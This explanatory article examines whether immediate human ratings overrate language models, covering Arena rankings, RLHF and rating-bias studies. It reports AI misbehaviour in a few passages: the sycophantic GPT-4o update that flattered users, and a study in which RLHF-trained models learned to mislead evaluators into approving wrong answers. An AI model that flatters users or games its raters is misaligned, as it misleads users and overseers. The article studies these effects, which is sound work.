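# Do immediate human ratings overestimate language models by rewarding fluency and coherence?

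## What are immediate ratings, and what is said to be wrong with them?

An immediate rating is a person's judgement of a language model's answer, given right after reading it or ending the conversation, and before using the answer for anything. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. A program can mark the replies to some prompts, such as sums, because they are either right or wrong. Many other prompts, such as requests for travel plans, advice or email drafts, have no answer key, so developers ask people to rate the replies. Critics of immediate ratings suspect that people rate an answer too highly when they have just read it.

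### How people rate answers

The simplest method is an absolute score. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Such a score is cheap to collect and easy to average, but it does not show why one answer got a 4 and another a 2.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, without having to decide what a score of 4 means. Chatbot products also collect optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because a user may give it for a correct answer or for a flattering one.

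Public arenas rank models by people's choices between pairs of answers. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, declaring a tie, or rejecting both answers with a vote of "both are bad". Only then does the site reveal which models wrote them. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes so far.

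To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each model one number, R, chosen so that the differences between the numbers match the observed votes as well as possible. On the usual Elo scale, and leaving ties aside, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

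The Chinese technology site IT之家 published the ranking for mid-October 2026 in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The leading model had 1525 points, the second 1507 and the thirtieth 1476. Under the formula, the leader would win about 53% of decisive votes against the second model and about 57% against the thirtieth. The top places therefore depend on rather small differences in how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, and a small bias in what people like could change the order.

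A rating is "immediate" if the rater gives it before using the output, and how quickly they give it matters little. An Arena visitor who runs a piece of code before voting on it has used the output, so that vote is not an immediate rating in the sense defined above. Visitors are free to do this, but how many do is a separate question.

### What the ratings decide

Companies use these ratings to compare models, to decide which ones to release and to train new ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Companies also put unreleased models on the site under codenames, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors' votes can influence which of these move forward.

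Training on ratings goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline it has four steps:

1. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. People rate or compare answers that the model writes.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It usually relies on the same Bradley-Terry idea as the Arena table, with a number for each answer instead of one for each language model.
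4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Real training combines user ratings with other signals. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and agreement with its own written rules alongside whether users like the answers. How much weight each signal gets matters a good deal, because a rating error that would only misinform readers of a leaderboard alters the product when the rating is used in training.

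Both effects appeared together in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and called the launch a mistake. The company's early assessment was that the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, but the update included several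 other changes, so the effect of the ratings cannot be isolated.

### The claim of 2026

The current version of this criticism comes from *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, in which Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that immediate feedback "may systematically overestimate model performance" because it rewards surface qualities such as fluency and coherence. They argue that these qualities are more noticeable when a text is generated and do not fully reflect how useful it is later. In their study, eight people rated their own chatbot conversations immediately, and some of them again about two days later. The claim appears in the discussion of the findings, and the word "may" is appropriate because the researchers did not measure how well anyone's tasks turned out.

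Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for a three-day itinerary in Lisbon. The reply is pleasant to read, with a heading for each day, a museum visit followed by lunch nearby, and a hotel with its price per night. However, the museum has closed for renovation, and the price is two years old. This example is invented, but one participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues found an itinerary useful for narrowing down his options and less dependable on hotel prices.

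Fluency is how grammatical, natural and easy to read the text is. Coherence is how well its parts fit together, whether or not they are true. The Lisbon plan would be just as coherent if the "nearby" restaurant were across the river. Fluency and coherence, like length, formatting and a confident tone, are surface qualities, which a reader can judge without checking the content. Downstream utility is how much the itinerary helps the traveller who acts on it.

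| Possible fault in the itinerary | When the traveller can notice it |
|---|---|
| Clumsy or ungrammatical sentences | On reading |
| Two lunches on the same day | On reading, with some attention |
| An outdated hotel price | On checking the hotel's site, or when booking |
| A closed museum | On checking the museum's site, or at the door |
| A third day too tiring to enjoy | On the third day |

A reader can see the first two faults in the text itself, but not that the museum is closed, because the sentence about it would read the same if the museum were open. A traveller could therefore read the plan carefully and still give it five out of five at the end of the chat.

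The contrast between "immediate" and "after the outcome" tends to hide a middle zone in the table, which covers what a rater could check without acting on the answer. The traveller, for example, could have discovered the closure and the price in a few minutes. Raters often skip such checks. Hosking and colleagues note that annotators look for shortcuts and so rely on properties that are easy to judge. In their data, agreement between raters (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, which is obvious at a glance, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. In 2026 Arena added a factuality measure that covers part of this zone by extracting checkable claims from answers and verifying them, as the Iranian agency Mehr News reported in *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

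### An older distinction

Researchers in machine translation faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. By the 1990s, evaluators scored translations separately for fluency (how natural they sounded in the target language) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning they kept). A system might translate a Portuguese notice that a museum closes on Mondays as "The museum opens on Mondays." That translation deserves a top score for fluency but a very low one for adequacy, and a single overall score would hide the difference.

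Translation differs from the 2026 claim because a judge who reads both languages can assess adequacy immediately. The remedy was to ask a second question of a rater able to answer it, without waiting for a tourist to use the translation. Whether the translation then serves the tourist is a separate question. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites work on large-scale machine translation in which the user's experience could differ considerably from an evaluation of the output alone.

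Elangovan and colleagues borrow a distinction from usability research, where rating scales and preference tests measure perception, while task time and errors measure performance. The two can diverge even when no language model is involved. They recount an older experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu for sorting categories, even though a one-level menu was much faster to use and led to fewer errors.

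### Three claims in one

The sentence by Gebreegziabher and colleagues and their proposed remedy combine three claims: immediate ratings are too high, surface qualities are the cause, and measures that take account of outcomes would correct the ratings. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

"Too high" is a claim about level, and it needs a standard. A pairwise vote has no level at all. It records that A pleased the voter more than B, and both may be dreadful. A ranking built on such votes can therefore overrate one model only relative to another. Even where a rating does have a level, the level can move. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points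 a month, on an average of 17.1%. They describe the voter as holding a threshold, r, and rejecting both answers when neither reaches it:

$$\text{both bad} \iff \max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

Here q is the quality of each answer as the voter perceives it. The share can rise because r has risen or because voters look harder and notice more flaws, which lowers q. The trend remained after controlling for the prompts and the site's design, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. So voters became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. The 2023 verdicts may have been too generous or the 2024 verdicts too harsh, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

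Ratings can be too high for reasons other than fluency. If the Lisbon itinerary were a bare list of places and prices, a traveller who had not checked that the museum was open might still rate it too highly, because of missing information. Raters may also give extra credit for polish and still rate too low overall, for instance because they distrust chatbots. When a voter compares two models that write equally well, the credit for polish should largely cancel. Arena extends its Bradley-Terry model with "style control", which takes features of style into account when it computes the ranking. This can help if style inflates the scores, but it does not correct for an error that both models make, such as recommending the closed museum.

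The third claim concerns outcome-aware measures, which depend on what happened when someone used the output. Examples include a test score, a completed task, a health result and a hindsight rating, which is a second score that the rater gives after seeing the result. These measures are noisy too, so they are not a perfect standard for correcting the first rating. If it rains in Lisbon for three days, a traveller may give a sensible plan a low score. Another traveller may skip the museum and never learn that it was closed. A later rating can thus be lower without being more accurate. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully tell whether their participants' revisions came from better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as more foreseeable once one knows it. Outcome-aware measures could still be useful if immediate ratings were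 right on average, because individual ratings could still be too high or too low.

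## What would show that a rating is too high?

A score of 4 out of 5 has no natural unit. Nobody has laid down how useful an itinerary must be to deserve a 4, so two travellers can give the same plan a 3 and a 4 without either being mistaken. Four tests can supply the standard that the claim by Gebreegziabher and colleagues needs:

1. The answer-key test: raters approve more answers than are correct.
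2. The re-rating test: people give the same output a lower score after using it.
3. The baseline test: a model's lead over human work shrinks once someone measures outcomes.
4. The training test: training raises a model's ratings but not its results.

### Approvals and correct answers

The answer-key test needs outputs that are either right or wrong, and raters who either approve or reject them. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. The false acceptance rate, $F$, is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. The false rejection rate, $M$, is the share of correct answers that they reject. The share of all answers that raters approve is then

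$$p = a(1-M) + (1-a)F$$

and the excess of approvals over correct answers is

$$p - a = (1-a)F - aM$$

The first term counts the wrong answers that raters accept, which raise the rating, and the second counts the correct answers that they reject, which lower it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its raters approve half of the wrong answers (F = 0.50) and reject a tenth of the correct ones (M = 0.10). They therefore approve 54 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, for a rating of 74, which is 14 points too high. If the same raters judge a model that gets 95 right, they approve about 88 answers, so its rating is about 7 points too low. The table uses the same F and M.

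| Correct answers (illustration) | Approved answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% | +26 points |
| 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 |
| 95% | 88% | −7 points |

The excess changes sign where accuracy equals F/(F + M). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language models that grade other models' answers, and the arithmetic is the same for human judges. In the paper's example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers (F) and rejects 10% of correct ones (M), so its raw approval rate is too high for any model below 75% accuracy and too low for any above it.

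So whether ratings are too high depends on how good the model is as well as on the raters' habits. The excess can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the raters in the example could approve every error and still underrate the model by 4.5 points, because they also reject a tenth of its correct answers. But underrating the model overall doesn't help a person who acts on one of those errors. The row with zero excess is similarly misleading, because about 8 wrong approvals in every 100 answers cancel about 8 wrong rejections.

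The test needs an accurate answer key. Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as correct when they check the machine judge, which is reasonable for their purpose but would be circular here. A key for human ratings has to come from something more reliable than another quick rating, such as running a program or having several people read a text without a time limit. The test doesn't work for requests without a key, such as the one for the Lisbon itinerary. The subtraction also makes sense only if an approval means "this is correct", and a thumbs-up may not mean that.

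### When the ranking survives

The approval formula can also be written as

$$p = F + (1-F-M)\,a$$

If F and M are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a more accurate model always gets more approvals, so the ranking can be correct even when the ratings are badly inflated. But the approval rates understate the differences between models. In the table, the models with 60% and 95% accuracy are 35 points apart, while their approval rates differ by only 14 points. The ratings are enough for a company that only wants to pick the better of two models, but not for a hospital that wants to know whether either model is good enough, because that depends on how accurate each one is.

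The multiplier 1 − F − M is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge who approves right and wrong answers equally often.

Ratings can rank models in the wrong order when raters make mistakes at different rates for different models. Suppose a second model gets 65% of its answers right, but its errors are easier to spot, so raters approve only 30% of them. With M still at 0.10, raters approve 69% of its answers overall. They approve 74% of the first model's answers because they approve half of its errors, so it ranks higher even though only 60% of its answers are right.

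Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. He compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, a third model called Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics questions, the judge's J was less uneven (0.52 and 0.40) and the two models were practically tied, yet the raw verdicts still put Gemma 4.6 points behind. Because Fiedler's judges were programs, his result shows that such reversals happen but not how often human raters produce them.

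To justify discarding a leaderboard, one would therefore have to show that people overrate some models more than others, not just that they overrate language models in general.

### Rating the same output twice

The re-rating test doesn't require a known correct answer. For example, a traveller might rate an itinerary 4 at the end of the chat and 3 after the trip. Because the same person rates the same output twice, differences in how people use the scale don't matter. A lower second rating shows that people came to think less of the output, but not that their second opinion is right. Asking repeatedly may also change the ratings. One participant told Gebreegziabher and colleagues that the repeated surveys had made her more aware of the chatbot's tendency to agree with her, and she became more critical of its supportive replies.

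Scores can fall on a second rating even when neither the output nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. Every rating involves some luck. The rater may have been in a good mood, skipped a weak paragraph, or pressed 5 when 4 would have done. If a researcher picks the outputs with the highest scores, many will have scored that high only by luck, and their second scores will be lower on average because the luck won't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts how Francis Galton described it over a century ago, when he found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves.

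The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the ratings, $r$, which is the share of the variation between scores that reflects lasting differences between the outputs. With an overall average of $\mu$, and in the simplest case, outputs with a first score of $x$ will have an average second score of

$$\mu + r\,(x-\mu)$$

Suppose the average rating is 3.5 and the reliability is 0.5. Outputs that a researcher chose because they scored 4.5 will average 3.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.0 when people rate them again, a drop of half a point without any bias. Outputs that first scored 2.5 will rise to an average of 3.0, but a study that follows up only high-scoring outputs will not include them.

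Medical researchers often encounter regression to the mean. A trial of a blood-pressure drug may admit only patients whose diastolic pressure measures at least 95, and Cambridge Blog's *the mean side of the force* (2022) points out that such patients will seem to improve spontaneously. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only people selected by their first scores. Five-point ratings by busy users probably contain a lot of measurement error.

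A study can unintentionally select conversations by their first rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a browser extension that asked for a second rating when the user opened an email on the same topic as an earlier chat and with similar wording. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings. The extension did not use the first rating to decide when to ask for the second. But people are more likely to book a trip that sounded good, and a booking produces a confirmation email, so this kind of trigger could favour conversations with high first ratings.

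The simplest way to account for regression to the mean is to re-rate every output. If nothing has changed, the high scores fall, the low ones rise and the average stays at 3.5. Another way is to collect two ratings of each output at the start, select outputs by one and use the other as the baseline. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends this for measurements in general. The outputs that scored 4.5 would already average 4.0 on the other early rating, and any further fall would need another explanation.

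Random assignment can separate the effect of using an output from regression to the mean. Suppose a researcher takes the outputs that scored 4.5 and randomly chooses which ones people use before rating them again. People rate the rest again after the same delay, without using them. Regression lowers both groups' averages to 4.0. If the used outputs average 3.6 (an invented figure), the extra 0.4 drop comes from using them, because the delay and the repeated question were the same for both groups. This inference would fail if the groups differed from the start, for instance if the comparison group consisted of outputs with an average first score.

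### A human baseline

The baseline test compares the fall in a model's scores with the fall in scores for human work. The best example is a pair of studies on research ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) had experts review proposals for projects on language models, some written by researchers and some by an AI system. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose a topic and received an idea at random, without knowing its source. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the papers from 1 to 10.

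| Average score | Before the project | After the project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The human ideas provide a baseline for estimating how much the first reviewers may have overrated the AI ideas. Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas, but they also fell by 0.63 for the human ideas, perhaps because reviewers hold a finished paper to a stricter standard than a proposal. The difference, about 1.35 points, is specific to the AI ideas. The same calculation gives 1.83 points for effectiveness, and both differences are statistically significant.

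The subtraction can show that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not whether they overrated both, because it removes whatever the two groups have in common. Showing that the AI ideas' lead shrank is also a weaker finding than showing that it reversed. After the projects, the human ideas scored higher on every measure in the table, but with each idea counted once, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

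Random assignment removes systematic selection, but groups of only 24 and 19 ideas can still differ by chance from the full set, and these did. In the 2024 study, all the AI ideas together averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and all the human ideas 5.1. The AI ideas that people went on to carry out had averaged 6.0, and the human ones 4.8. Some regression to the mean was therefore to be expected, downwards for the AI ideas and upwards for the human ones. Reviewers' scores were also rather unreliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, one half's choice of the best and worst quarters matched the other's 56.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

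Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the whole result. In the worst case, the first scores were pure noise around each group's average. By a rough calculation, the AI ideas would then have lost about 0.5 points and the human ideas would have gained almost 0.3. Together, these shifts would account for nearly 0.8 of the 1.83 points, so at least one point would remain.

### Ratings before and after training

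The training test compares how much training changes ratings with how much it changes results. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on reward signals that imitate human judgement. Human evaluators then judged, under a time limit, whether answers from before and after the training were correct. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of a reading-comprehension task and by 14.3 points in a programming task, while correctness barely changed.

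This design avoids the problem of strict and lenient raters, provided that they are equally strict on both occasions. If accuracy stays at $a$, the excess formula gives the change in approval as

$$\Delta p = (1-a)\,\Delta F - a\,\Delta M$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If the false acceptance rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the model's approval rises by 8 points even though it gives no more correct answers.

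Such a result proves that the *improvement* in the ratings is too large, but their level might still be too low. If a model's accuracy stays at 60% while raters approve 56% of its answers before training and 60% after, the gain is illusory but the final rating is accurate. Training might also improve something the researchers did not measure. If people rate general helpfulness and the researchers count only correct answers, a clearer explanation could deserve its higher score. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their evaluators only about correctness.

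### Why a fall does not point to fluency

None of the four tests shows why a rating fell. It may have fallen because good writing had impressed people too much, or because they had lacked a piece of information, such as the museum's closure.

The research ideas are a good case for this because reviewers had no obvious difference in style to go by. Si and colleagues used a language model to rewrite every proposal, human or AI, into one style, and in a small check experts could tell the two kinds apart only half the time, no better than chance. A difference in length may have survived the rewriting, since the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. Even so, fluency seems unlikely to explain most of the fall in ratings, which was much steeper for the AI ideas.

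The reviewers' comments suggest other reasons. Before the projects, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that its method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards they had results, and they also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs, which almost nobody had raised at the proposal stage. Si and colleagues also found that in six of the AI projects the researchers had replaced a planned evaluation by people with a cheaper automatic one, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion. Most of these reasons involve missing information or optimism, which could also have raised the score of a badly written proposal.

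To find out how fluency affects ratings, an experiment has to vary the writing and measure the outcome. Researchers could prepare two versions of the Lisbon itinerary with the same places, prices and mistakes, one polished and one plain. Each traveller would receive one version at random and rate it before and after the trip. The numbers below are invented.

| Version (illustration) | Before the trip | After the trip | Change |
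|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 4.4 | 3.4 | −1.0 |
| Plain | 3.8 | 3.2 | −0.6 |

In this example, the polished version is rated 0.6 points higher than the plain one before the trip and 0.2 points higher after it. The remaining advantage may exist because a well-written plan is easier to follow in the street. The 0.4 points that the writing added only to the first rating make up less than half of the polished version's 1.0-point fall. The plain version's rating fell by 0.6 points even though it had no polish.

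Experiments that vary style but stop at the first rating fill in only the "before" column, so they can show that polish raises scores but not that the extra credit is undeserved. If the ratings of both versions later fell by the same amount, travellers would have overrated both for some reason other than polish, even though they preferred the polished one throughout.

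## Do style and presentation raise ratings when the content stays the same?

Psychologists have tested the effect of style on its own with printed statements and lectures, where the words are easy to keep identical. Separating style from content is harder with a language model's answers, because rewriting an answer in another style tends to change what it says.

### Why easy reading might raise a rating

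Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. It describes the reader's experience, whereas the fluency of a text is a property of its language. Good grammar can increase processing fluency, but so can clear print, familiar words and repetition. According to the usual explanation, readers notice that a statement feels easy to take in but not why, and they treat that ease as a sign that the statement is true. The psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued in a 2009 review that many sources of ease affect people's judgement in much the same way.

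Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested in 1999 whether legibility affects how people judge the truth of short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". They printed some statements in colours that stood out from the white background and others in colours that were harder to read. The colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, but participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance and the easier ones somewhat more often.

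Making text harder to read does not seem to make people think harder, even if ease makes them trust a first impression. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues gave 40 students three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Of the students who read the problems in normal print, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read them in a faint font. But in 2015 other researchers pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. So there is little reason to think that a badly written itinerary would prompt a traveller to look up the museum's opening hours.

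Experiments on teaching are more relevant to the claim about chatbots because they measured how much students learned as well as their impressions. In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which a lecturer explained, in the same words, why calico cats are almost always female. In one, the lecturer stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly. In the other, the lecturer hunched over notes and read from them haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember about half of the material, while the others expected to remember about a quarter. Both groups recalled roughly a quarter. In a later experiment with a half-hour lecture, a fluent lecturer again made students more confident without improving their test scores.

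The students who saw the halting lecturer therefore predicted their scores fairly well, and the smooth delivery caused the overestimate. Critics of immediate ratings are concerned about this pattern, although the students were judging their own memory, not whether the lecturer was right.

Elangovan and colleagues connect this research to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences a person's judgement of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed raters answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false. Although raters were told to judge the facts regardless of the request, they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers. A good impression may likewise make an answer seem more accurate. This matters beyond chatbot rankings, because 9 of the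 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals used impression-based rating scales to judge whether a model's answers were factually correct and complete.

### A confident tone

Hosking and colleagues used a hidden instruction in the prompt to tell a language model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the answers, with instructions to check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because the hidden instruction might also change how often the model was wrong, the researchers carefully marked a smaller set of answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

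| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. The error rate reported by crowdworkers was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for confident ones.

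The content did not stay the same in this experiment. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The comparison with the researchers' own marking allows for this only roughly. They marked about 60 answers in each tone, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is a difference of only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. An instruction to be persuasive might also lead a model to make errors that are harder to spot, and crowdworkers would then miss more of them regardless of the tone.

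Even so, the difference between cautious and confident answers is large, and not every change of style seems to have the same effect. Hosking and colleagues also asked for very simple and very complex language. The crowdworkers reported errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowdworkers therefore missed most errors in both, in similar proportions, so complex language did not hide mistakes the way a confident tone apparently did.

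Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to receive higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, because good answers may sound more assertive. A cautious tone can also be useful. If the model has no recent information about the museum, saying "I am not certain" alerts the traveller to check, and a rater who marks the answer down for it is penalising useful caution.

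### Length, lists and jargon

Length is the most studied surface quality. Its effect on ratings depends on what the extra words contain, which is why the results can seem contradictory. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some imitated an English learner's spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The researchers edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not made the mistakes they wanted.

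The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Wu and Aji also had 20 people they call experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judge a sample of 200 pairs. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which can be used to calculate an expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win.

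| Expected share of wins for the first version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, against several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, against correct but half as long | 67% | 68% |
| Correct, against correct with grammar mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Short and correct, against long with major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Correct with grammar mistakes, against major errors | 49% | 78% |

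The crowdworkers preferred long answers to short ones more strongly than they preferred correct answers to ones with major errors. When length and correctness conflicted, they leaned towards the long answer with major errors. The experts valued length about as much but usually rejected answers with major errors. The experts' percentages are less certain because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

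But a 50-word answer leaves out material that a 100-word answer includes, so this experiment does not separate length from content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite an answer so that it had more of one feature, such as length or technical jargon, while changing as little else as possible. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because any accidental effect of rewriting should be present in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

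People mostly disliked padding and jargon. In pairs that had a clear winner, they chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of "healthy blood pressure", 20.9% of the time. But they strongly favoured answers with more structure, such as numbered lists. Flattery neither helped nor hurt on these questions, since the version that agreed more with the user won about half the time.

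Each percentage is based on about 90 pairs, so the share for length could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 45%. The participants also had to justify every choice in writing and knew that the researchers might reject careless work, which gave them a reason to notice repetition that visitors to a chatbot site don't have. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that people simply like more words. Both studies are better explained by raters rewarding length when it adds information, or seems to. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that scores rose with length until the answers began to repeat themselves.

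Bharadwaj and colleagues scored the same pairs with reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. The models rated the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs and the version with more jargon higher in 47.5%. They also rated vague answers, which made many general claims, above specific ones in about 61% of pairs. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise, and they chose the vague answers far less often than the models did.

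The training data suggest how such a gap can arise. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train these reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. Yet when Bharadwaj and colleagues varied only the jargon, people preferred the answer without it in about four out of five pairs. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with technical knowledge. A reward model trained only on which answer won can learn to reward the terms themselves, even if the raters were rewarding the knowledge. Some of the padding and jargon in chatbots' answers may therefore come from how reward models generalise from ratings, and not from raters' tastes.

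### A pause before the answer

Ratings can also depend on something outside the text. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer from GPT-4o began to appear. Participants used the answers for three short writing or advice tasks, such as composing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. At the end they rated the assistant from 1 to 7.

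| Average rating | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People who waited longer rated the answers as more thoughtful. People who waited 9 seconds also found the answers more useful (6.44) than those who waited 2 seconds (6.19), while the 20-second group did not differ clearly from either. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or on whether the answers met expectations. Because the researchers tested seven ratings, one or two could differ by chance. The result for usefulness (p = 0.028) could more easily be due to chance than the result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007).

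Participants wrote their own prompts, so the answers differed between groups. But the same model wrote all the answers, and the delay did not change how many prompts people sent, so their quality should have been about equal on average. One weakness is that Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose actual delays ran well over the assigned time. Because they did this after random assignment, the remaining groups may differ systematically.

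Processing fluency can't explain this result, since a long wait makes a conversation less smooth. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the system was thinking or processing. Tan and colleagues also describe earlier research on image generators in which users sometimes rated identical images more highly after a longer wait. If people take time as evidence of effort, a slow model could get slightly higher ratings than its answers deserve. The effect is modest, about a third of a point out of seven, and several participants took the longest waits as a sign of technical trouble.

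### Style control in arena rankings

Experiments like these are too slow for ranking hundreds of models, so the arenas adjust for style statistically. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. When the group adjusted for length and formatting, the ranking changed.

The usual Bradley-Terry model explains a vote only by the difference between the two models' numbers, R. Arena adds terms for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold passages and lists. In terms of the natural logarithm of the odds, the extended model can be written as

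$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A - R_B) + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3 + \beta_4 x_4$$

Each x measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's. Each coefficient β shows how strongly the votes follow that feature. If every β is zero, the formula is the ordinary one.

A regression estimates the coefficients and the models' scores together from the votes. It can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same model writes more than its opponent on some prompts and less on others. If models tend to win more often on the prompts where they write more, the coefficient for length rises, and models that usually write long answers lose some points.

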